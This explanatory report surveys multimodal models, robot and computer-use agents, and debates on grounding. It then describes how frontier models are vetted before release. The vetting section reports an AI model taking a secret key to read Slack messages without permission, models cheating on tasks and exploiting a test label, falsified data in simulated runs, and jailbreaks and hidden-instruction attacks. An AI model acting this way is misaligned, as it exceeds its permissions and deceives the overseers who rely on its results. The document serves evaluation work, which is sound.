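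Two years after Gato, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) introduced another generalist agent and reported that there was still no known work demonstrating generalisation from one domain to another. De Freitas was right that scale would matter a great deal, but it first brought gains in models that learned from text and pictures on the internet. Developers added actions to those models later, when the models already had broad knowledge.

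### Native multimodal models

Gato showed that one network could process mixed tokens. Chameleon, a family of models that Meta published in 2024, could also generate them. Its tokeniser turned a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 codebook numbers, and the model predicted text and picture tokens in whatever order they came, so it could produce an illustrated recipe in a single pass. The largest version had 34 billion parameters and took about 4.3 million processor-hours to train. Training was unstable because the two kinds of token competed within the same weights and pushed the network's internal values higher and higher. Meta's researchers had to add steps to limit those values.

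OpenAI's GPT-4o, also from 2024, shows the practical appeal of a single network. In ChatGPT's previous voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. This took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4, and the second model received no information about the speaker's tone. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, images and sound together, and the model responded in about a third of a second.

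Google has described its Gemini models as natively multimodal since 2023, but the word "native" has two meanings. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) points out that it can refer to training (the model learns from several kinds of data from the start of pretraining) or to structure (the model takes in and produces pixels without a separately pretrained encoder). A model can be native in the first sense and still contain such an encoder, so readers can learn little about a product's design from the label.

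Developers can combine images and text through early or late fusion. In late fusion, a picture goes through an image encoder before its vectors join the text, while in early fusion, patches of the picture go almost directly into the shared network. Companies rarely publish enough detail to compare the two, and their models differ in too many other ways. To compare the designs, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, varying the design, size and mixture of data.

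Shukor and colleagues found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Early fusion did better in the smaller models, was more efficient to train and was easier to deploy. This is good evidence that a general system does not need a separate vision encoder. But even their largest models had only a few billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. They also trained both designs from scratch, whereas a company often already has a trained encoder and language model. They acknowledge that joining such parts takes remarkably little data, which is why developers still do it.

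They also tried a mixture of experts, a design in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Some sub-networks came to specialise in pictures and others in text, and performance improved significantly. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) saw the same specialisation in *Beyond Language Modeling*. Their explanation is that language needs a model with a large capacity, while vision needs a lot of data. A mixture of experts provides the capacity without running the whole network for every token. Gemini 3 Pro uses this design, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

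Tong and colleagues report that visual and language data complement each other, and that training on both gives a model abilities useful in later tasks. This would encourage anyone hoping to reach AGI through multimodal training. But learning to generate images does not necessarily make a model better at understanding them. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* cautions that the two abilities may merely coexist in one network.

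### Generating pictures and sound

A model like Chameleon generates images the same way it generates text, one token after another. This lets a language model generate images itself, using the whole conversation as context. OpenAI adopted this approach for the image generator it added to GPT-4o in 2025. But the model must generate hundreds or thousands of tokens in sequence for each image, and the codebook (the fixed set of image tokens) limits how fine the detail can be.

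Diffusion works on the whole picture at once. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* calls latent diffusion the "de facto standard approach" for image and video models. "Latent" means that an encoder first compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, which makes the work cheaper. During training, the developer mixes random noise into each number:

noisy value = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

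Here a is the share of the original signal that remains, from 1 (a clean picture) down to 0 (pure noise). If the original value is 2, the noise is −1 and a is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1. The network receives this noisy value, a and the caption, and estimates the noise. If it correctly estimates −1, simple arithmetic recovers the original 2. Training reduces the squared error of these estimates over a huge number of pictures.

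To generate a picture, the system starts with pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it, usually a few dozen times. The user's request guides each estimate.

Some developers now combine the two methods. Black Forest Labs, a German company, built Flux 3 around one transformer with separate encoders and decoders for images, video, audio and actions, and trains it with a method related to diffusion. The Decoder's *Flux 3 generates videos with native audio up to 20 seconds long* reports that viewers in the company's own tests preferred Flux 3's clips to those of Luma Ray 3.2, an older rival, 93% of the time. They preferred Flux 3 to Google's Gemini Omni Flash 52% of the time, which is close to a tie. No independent group had tested the model.

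Qwen3.5-Omni has two linked parts. A "thinker" takes in text, pictures, sound and video and writes the answer, and a "talker" converts it to speech. Alibaba pretrained the model on more than 100 million hours of audiovisual material. The Decoder reports Alibaba's claim that the model can write computer code from spoken instructions and a video, though it was not trained to do so. This would be a small example of abilities combining across kinds of data.

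### Controlling robots

In 2023, Google DeepMind presented RT-2, which uses models trained on internet data to control a robot. The developers took models that could already answer questions about pictures and trained them further on robot recordings, with each movement written as a string of numbers like the ones described above. They kept web pictures and text in the training data so that the models would not lose what they had already learned. The resulting vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement.

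RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had far less general training. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although it had not learned about extinction from robot recordings. Gato's developers had hoped for this kind of transfer, but RT-2 transferred only knowledge. It could apply a familiar movement to a new object but learned no new movements from the web. Its largest version was also slow, issuing one to three commands a second.

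Many later systems use diffusion or a similar method to generate smooth movements several steps at a time, and leave planning to a second model. Google's current robots divide the work this way. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 as a vision-language-action model that lets a humanoid robot walk, crouch and tidy a cluttered room. It also claimed that the system can adapt to a new robot body within hours. If that holds up outside the company, it would save a lot of work, since Gato and RT-2 depended on recordings from particular robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a companion model that takes in text, pictures, video and sound but produces only text. This model works out what has to happen, calls on other tools and judges whether the robot has succeeded.

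### Using a computer

A computer is easier for a model to control than a robot is. A program called a harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a text instruction, such as to click a given point or type a name. The harness carries out the instruction and sends a new screenshot, repeating this until the model reports that it has finished.

OSWorld, a test from 2024, consisted of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as spreadsheets and web browsers. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12%. Researchers have since written harder versions, whose scores are not comparable with those from the original test.

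On one of these, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes a task, an estimate OpenAI obtained by simulating delays. That is tolerable for a task that runs overnight but too slow for someone waiting at the screen, so speed has become as much of an issue as accuracy. OpenAI updated the harness in its Codex coding product to make computer use faster, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model it sells for fast computer use on a large scale.

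### Frontier models in late 2026

Developers have come much closer to building one model that accepts every kind of input than one that produces every kind of output. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists text, pictures, sound, video and PDF documents as inputs for all four Gemini 4 models. However, Gemini 4 Carbon, the most capable of the four, cannot generate pictures or sound. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, accepts text and pictures but produces only text.

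Companies cover the other outputs with separate models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists models for pictures, speech, music, video and robotics separately. Some of these models share a foundation. For instance, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that the image generator is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The most ambitious model is Gemini Omni. It began with video but should eventually "create and edit anything from any input", according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). Separate models make commercial sense because a customer who wants a spreadsheet checked should not have to pay for a system that can also compose music. As a result, the "general system" in a product is often several models behind one chat window.

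Models have quickly become better at understanding images. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, gave a record score of 62.4% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images. By April 2026, Google DeepMind had an open model with 31 billion parameters, Gemma 4, that scored 76.9% on the harder MMMU Pro, up from 49.7% for the previous generation. Some of that gain may have come from better reasoning, because Gemma 4 was tested in its thinking mode.

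Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares several frontier models on chart reading, computer use and robot control.

| Model | Chartography (charts) | OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | RoboDojo Sim (robotics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 89.3% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | 87.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% | 83.5% | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 79.5% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% | 81.5% | not given |

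Anthropic published these figures to promote its own model, and OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. The computer-use scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so Fable 5.2's 89.3% does not mean it completed nine tasks in ten.

The robotics result is the most surprising. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, which test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences of actions and open-ended instructions. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on them. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says the model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that it improved even on robotics tasks it was not explicitly trained on. If independent testers confirm this, it will be much stronger evidence of transfer than Gato provided. However,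 Anthropic ran the test itself, and because Fable 5.2 produces only text, the score partly reflects how well the harness turns that text into movements.

Physical work remains the weakest of the three areas. Fable 5.2 still fell well short of a perfect score in a simulation, where objects behave predictably and nothing breaks. Anthropic's table gives no scores for RoboDojo's other 18 tasks, which use real robots. Anthropic has shown Fable 5.2 solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap with real robots, but a video of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

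These models are also worse at reading charts than at working with text. The best score in the table is below 75%, on a skill analysts use daily. An agent that misreads a chart may reason correctly from the wrong number, which makes the mistake hard for the report's reader to spot. Robot errors can cause physical harm, and Google DeepMind tells customers not to use its robotics models in healthcare, transport or any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

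## Does general intelligence need more than text?

Claude Fable 5.2 may be good at controlling a simulated robot because it learned a lot about the physical world from language, or because it can also take in images.

Accepting pictures lets a model do things a text-only model cannot, such as describe a photograph. It is less clear whether training on pictures, sound or movement also improves abilities that models learn poorly from text, such as working out from a written description whether a stack of boxes will fall. The cleanest experiment would train two models that differ only in the extra data and give both the same written questions. At frontier scale, this would mean paying to train a second frontier model, so most of the evidence comes from smaller or less controlled comparisons.

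### Can words get their meaning from other words?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad proposes connecting only some basic words directly to the senses and learning others through them. A child who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

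*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would learn the features that connect words to things. Language models are neural networks, so his argument does not apply to them directly, but a network that learns only from text still cannot observe the things its words refer to, such as horses.

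*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a story about an octopus to argue against language models. The octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to messages between two English speakers on separate islands. Once it can predict their replies well, it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only answer "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it the bear question.

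Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. It does not refute the prediction, because chatbots have also learned from people's ratings and often from pictures. Their other claim, that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone, is harder to test. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. A system could lack meaning in that sense and still do a job well, which is all that most definitions of AGI require.

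### What a child sees and what a chatbot reads

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 1,150 trillion bytes. He put the text used to train a language model at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 20 trillion bytes. By these estimates, the child has received over 50 times as much data as the model.

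By 2026 he had dropped most of that advantage. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his newer estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes, about as much data as a four-year-old has seen. Spread over 16,000 hours, that is only 1.7 megabytes a second.

The answer depends heavily on where along the visual system someone measures. The table applies several published rates to the same 16,000 hours.

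| Where the data are counted | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Colour receptors of one eye | 1.6 billion | 11,500 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, implied by LeCun in 2026 | 14 million | 100 terabytes |
| Leaving the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 7 terabytes |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.07 terabytes |

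The receptor figure is Zheng and Meister's estimate, as summarised in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. The last two rates are from *The restless brain*, a review of brain activity. LeCun said in 2024 that his total had reached the child's visual cortex, but by the review's figures over 99.9% of it would not have got there.

Recordings from single nerve cells support LeCun's newer estimate over his 2024 one, which requires 80 bits a second from every optic nerve fibre. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives average rates of 13 to 21 bits a second for retinal cells in guinea pigs and about 2 to 3 in rabbits. People have about a million fibres in each optic nerve, so similar rates would give a child roughly 30 to 300 terabytes of visual data by age four. Even that range may be too high, because neighbouring fibres often carry overlapping information.

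Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Lex Fridman objected in the interview that language is already compressed, because people discard most of what they see before they write anything down. An hour of looking at a ceiling provides far more bytes than a page about gravity. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but thinks the repetition helps a child learn how objects behave.

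His argument is stronger on efficiency. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear only 105 million words in four years. A language model is trained on tens of thousands of times as many. Something besides the quantity of language must help the child, perhaps sight, touch, movement or evolved abilities. Sight cannot be essential, because children born blind learn to speak and reason.

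A large supply of video is not enough either. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni on recordings that run for over 6,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun could reply that such models learn the wrong thing from video, and that a child also acts and sees what happens next.

### Models that predict the world

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. Others use the term more loosely. *From language models to world models*, by the French data protection authority CNIL, distinguishes systems that model the real world from LeCun's kind, which must also anticipate its possible futures.

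A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the pattern on a carpet it has not yet seen. LeCun says models that try to predict every pixel end up with a blurry average. His design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), ignores such detail and reduces this error instead:

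Error = | P(E(x), z) − E′(y) |

Here x is what the system has seen, y is what it must predict, and z specifies which part of the scene, or the result of which action, to predict. The encoders E and E′ turn x and y into vectors, and P makes the prediction. If the encoders leave out the carpet's pattern, P doesn't have to predict it. But the developer has to keep the encoders from producing the same vector for every scene, which would make the error zero without the encoders learning anything. One way is to make E′ a slowly updated copy of E.

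The best results for this design come from Meta, where LeCun worked on it. In a 2025 study, Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a video model, on pairs of clips, one of which showed an impossible event, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. They scored the model as correct when its prediction error was higher for the impossible clip. V-JEPA got about 98% right on one such test, while a pixel-predicting model and multimodal language models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on one week of video did better than chance. V-JEPA 2, the next model, was trained on over a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, and robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time.

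This is evidence that models can learn some physics from video without words, though the test clips were simple. On Meta's harder IntPhys 2 benchmark, most models scored close to chance, while people were almost perfect.

LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). He says AMI's video models already spot impossible events, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found in 2026 that AMI had announced no models or benchmark results. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and language models complementary, a more modest position than LeCun's.

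Google DeepMind has pursued the approach LeCun rejects. Its Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description at 24 frames a second and lets a user or an AI agent move around in it. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. That year, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether Google's video generator Veo 3 could solve small mazes by producing a video of the route. It solved 78% of them within ten attempts each, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

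These systems weaken LeCun's claim about blurry averages, because a modern generator can generate a single plausible future in sharp detail. But that future may still be physically wrong, and an agent trained in Genie would learn such errors along with the correct physics.

### How far text has gone

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence for the view that text is enough. DeepSeekMath-V2, a text-only model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, according to the company. The best human entrant scored 90. The mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 are less clear evidence, because their frontier models also process images.

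Text-only models have also done well at tasks that seem to require sight. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites successes in answering questions about images, solving visual puzzles and directing robots. In many of these cases, another program turned the scene into words or carried out the movements, so the language model supplied only part of the ability.

In mathematics and programming, unlike in most physical tasks, a developer can check a proof or run a program automatically and reward the model when it works. A robot learning to fold laundry gets feedback much more slowly and may break something each time it fails. Bender and Koller imagined a model that had read all the Java code on GitHub but had never seen any of it run. Modern coding models can run code, which gives them contact with something outside language without a camera or a body. LeCun allows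 for this kind of grounding, saying that the reality "could be simulated".

### Do models trained on different data converge?

If text and pictures eventually taught a network the same things, developers could use whichever was cheaper. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that as vision models and language models grow, their measures of how similar things are become more alike. It suggests that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) adds that the shared structure reflects fine distinctions that people also make.

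Huh and colleagues measured this with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the share of matching picture-caption pairs in the two lists.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with much larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million pairs, they shared only 0.8%, while two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62%. In a small collection, any other car may be the closest match to a photograph of a car, but in a large one the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

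When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood as the collection grew, agreement stayed stable. So the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100–250 words, which suggests that missing description doesn't fully explain it.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to vision models as they get better at reasoning tests. But Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that they still do if the captions are clean and informative enough. Both teams found much less similarity between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

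Some similarity between networks may come from their similar design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares only language models, found that untrained networks were more alike (0.864 on a common measure of similarity) than trained ones (0.612).

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) goes beyond comparing similarities by transferring a vector from a text-only model to a vision-language model. The vector makes the text-only model more likely to produce a given word. When the experimenters rotated it to fit the vision-language model and added it to one region of an image, that model reported a different object there. This is good evidence that the text-only model had learned something compatible with sight, at least for naming objects. It does not show that the text-only model could catch a ball or judge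 whether a shelf would hold.

### Experiments on transfer

In the experiments that measure transfer most directly, it is much stronger in some directions than in others. Knowledge from the internet clearly helps robots. In Google DeepMind's tests of RT-2, a 5-billion-parameter version succeeded in unfamiliar situations about 9% of the time when trained on robot data alone, and 44% of the time when also trained on internet pictures and text. Google's *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes another robot model that more than doubled its success on some planning tasks by training on a broad mixture of data.

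There is much less evidence that pictures improve reasoning in words. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gives exam results with and without vision. The model scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam either way. With vision, its score rose from 157 to 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but fell from 36 to 30 out of 150 on a school mathematics contest. Some of the gains may simply come from seeing the diagrams in the questions.

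Training on new kinds of data can even weaken a model's existing skills. The smallest PaLM-E model, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 87% of its performance at generating language after multimodal training, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4%. A small network apparently has to overwrite old skills to learn new ones.

Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta measured this competition in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). Their formula predicts a model's error, or loss, on two kinds of data together:

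Joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. C measures how much the two kinds of data help each other, and the last two terms measure how much they compete. Competition shrinks as the model and dataset grow, so if C is positive, the benefit of combining the data eventually exceeds the competition. For speech and text, the formula predicted that this would happen at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Meta's researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters, which did better than separate speech and text models. However, they measured how well it predicted tokens, and better prediction does not guarantee better reasoning.

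Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's to see what text leaves out. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant a word is and how strongly people experience the thing it names through smell or with their feet. The models matched people well on emotional qualities, less well on the senses, and worst on bodily movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities. This suggests that images provide some of the visual information missing from text, though these models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways.

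### Interaction before modalities

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that developers will not reach AGI by combining models of text, vision and action. He says AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook.

Spiegel doubts that predicting tokens teaches a model how the world works. People who think it does often cite a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello, because researchers could recover the position of the pieces from its internal state. Spiegel answers that a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while a description of a kitchen always leaves something out. The network had also learned rules of thumb that fail in some games. He suspects that language models similarly rely on a vast number of rules about which words go together.

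He objects to multimodal models because their separate encoders cut connections that a learner needs between the senses. One picture can have many good captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction in many ways, so training that pulls matching pairs together oversimplifies how they relate. He would rather use one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, walking and handling objects. The learner would then form its own concepts by interacting with its surroundings.

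Some developers have moved partly toward Spiegel's approach. Chameleon and other early-fusion models process text and images in a shared network, and coding agents learn by acting and seeing the result. But systems assembled from separate parts have also improved faster than one would expect from his essay. Spiegel offers no experiment in which an embodied learner overtakes a multimodal model, and he admits that his approach may have little commercial appeal while the existing one keeps solving customers' problems.

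### What each definition requires

Training on text has brought models a long way towards meeting the definitions that leave out physical work, such as those of METR and of Morris and colleagues, and none of the experiments above shows that a system needs a body to meet them. A system would still need to read charts, drawings and screens, because much office work depends on them. Adding vision as an input may be enough for that, even if it does little for reasoning.

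A system that handled only text could score at most 80 out of 100 on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, because it would miss the points for visual and auditory processing. In the profile that Burnell and colleagues propose, it would show a serious weakness in perception. Under both frameworks, a text-only system that excelled at mathematics would fall short of AGI by definition, no matter how much it could infer about the world from text.

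Gubrud and Spiegel include physical work in AGI, and OpenAI's Charter may too. Under definitions like these, a system needs sensors and some way to act. The RT-2 results suggest that it can learn what objects are from the internet, but not how to handle them. RT-2 learned no new movements from internet data, and even V-JEPA 2 needed recordings from real robots before it could control one.

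## What does vetting before release involve, and how long does it take?

A system that can see, speak and operate a computer can go wrong in more ways than a system that only writes, so its developer has more to check before releasing it. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, attacks it, tests the safeguards around it, and observes how it behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Outsiders usually run their own tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these steps in detail.

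### Testing what the model can do

Capability evaluations in biology mostly resemble exams. OpenAI gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work, mostly about fixing failed experiments, because it believes that hands-on skill is one of the main things would-be makers of biological weapons lack. On the virology set, 36 experts had averaged 22%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. Astra crossed the threshold on three of the four sets, so OpenAI treats it as "High" capability, meaning that it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It stayed below the threshold on all of the harder tests for the "Critical" level, which concern helping experts create new ones.

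Cybersecurity tests are closer to real work. Astra got full marks on a benchmark that required it to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had memorized some of the flaws during training. On a new set of flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its best success rate was 31.5%. OpenAI's security experts then asked it to break into a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and wrote working attacks. OpenAI classified it as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

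Tests of autonomy examine whether a model can do long projects alone, especially AI research, because a model that speeds up its own development could leave people little time to react. OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the company's threshold. METR instead estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR's best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to almost six hours.

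### Attacks, safeguards and conduct

Red-teamers try to make a model do what its developer wants to prevent. Many look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help it should refuse. Others hide malicious instructions in an email or web page and see whether an agent follows them. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

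Much red-teaming now uses AI attackers. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks took 200,000 processor-hours. A thousand processors could do that in a little over eight days, so a rich company can save some of the time red-teaming takes by paying for more processors.

Developers supplement the model's own refusals with classifiers, smaller models that scan conversations for dangerous content. They have to test the whole system for two opposite mistakes, allowing dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The British government's summary of two years of testing, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest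 picture yet*, reports that safeguards are improving but that testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way.

Conduct tests look for harm that no user asked for. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the office chat program, without asking permission.

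### Outside testers and the decision to release

Several organisations test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments evidence about the safety of frontier systems, and has been building its testing team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR focuses on autonomy, and Apollo Research on deception and sabotage.

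How much outside evaluators can learn depends on what the developer gives them. METR (2026) had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It received the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, instructions for setting up OpenAI's harness, and answers to a questionnaire. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR discloses this at the top of the report, so readers can at least take it into account.

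An outside test may also cover much less than its name suggests. METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment or its potential for misuse, including help with weapons. It had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review found many cases of cheating on the tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results against the company's safety framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The system card leaves out details that could help attackers, and it isn't always finished on launch day. OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in the four weeks after release, once to correct health scores from a test it had set up wrongly.

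Employees may have been using a model for some time before its release. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company made Astra pass a set of conduct tests before wider internal use.

### What sets the minimum time

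A developer can run many of these tests at the same time, so the minimum vetting time depends on the longest series of steps that must be done in order. Adding computers does little to shorten some of those steps.

Testers first have to find the model's best performance. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the instructions were poor, the model wasn't given a tool it needed or it refused to answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct. The warning line was 80%, so whether Astra crossed it depended on how refusals were counted. To deal with these problems, testers try different instructions and tools, and use a version trained not to refuse. Even then, OpenAI says, a model may be able to do more than its results show.

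The tests also need checking. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra inferred that only one would, from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

Human trials take even longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Of its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, 77 could use AI models and 76 had only the internet. The trial held 39 sessions over about three months, and 25 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. The results appeared in February 2026, by which time more capable models existed. Requiring such a trial before every release would delay each model by at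 least about three months.

OpenAI works around this by assuming the worst. It gave Astra the safeguards for High biological capability based on the question sets, while acknowledging that laboratory trials might eventually show they were unnecessary. This shortcut is sensible as long as the company's safeguards are good enough for the level it assumes, but it doesn't help show that they work.

Long tasks add days to vetting. Astra needed 29 hours to break into the browser, and the experts then found that the version they had given it lacked some of the protections in the public one. Adapting the attack took another 12 hours. Testers can run ten such attempts at once, but each new round that builds on the last adds another day or two. Shortening the tasks saves time but can miss slower successes. OpenAI's test of whether a model can improve another model allows five hours instead of the original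 ten, so a model that would have succeeded in the seventh hour gets no credit.

Developers may also change a model after outside testing has begun. While testing GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. METR also tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one customers received. Rerunning old attacks shows whether a repair has stopped them, but it may not reveal new faults the repair has introduced. A developer that keeps improving a model until launch day therefore releases a version nobody has fully tested.

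Since the summer of 2026, testers have also had to make sure a dangerous model cannot escape from the test. AISI published an account of its own security changes in October and said some of the work was unfinished.

### How many trials are enough?

Rare failures need a great many trials. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, testers set that chance to 5%:

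(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to p = 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Whether a limit is low enough depends on the harm, since a thousand deleted databases a day would be intolerable, while a thousand rude answers would be a nuisance.

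Apollo's work on Astra shows why the number of test runs matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped at 300 runs, it would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification.

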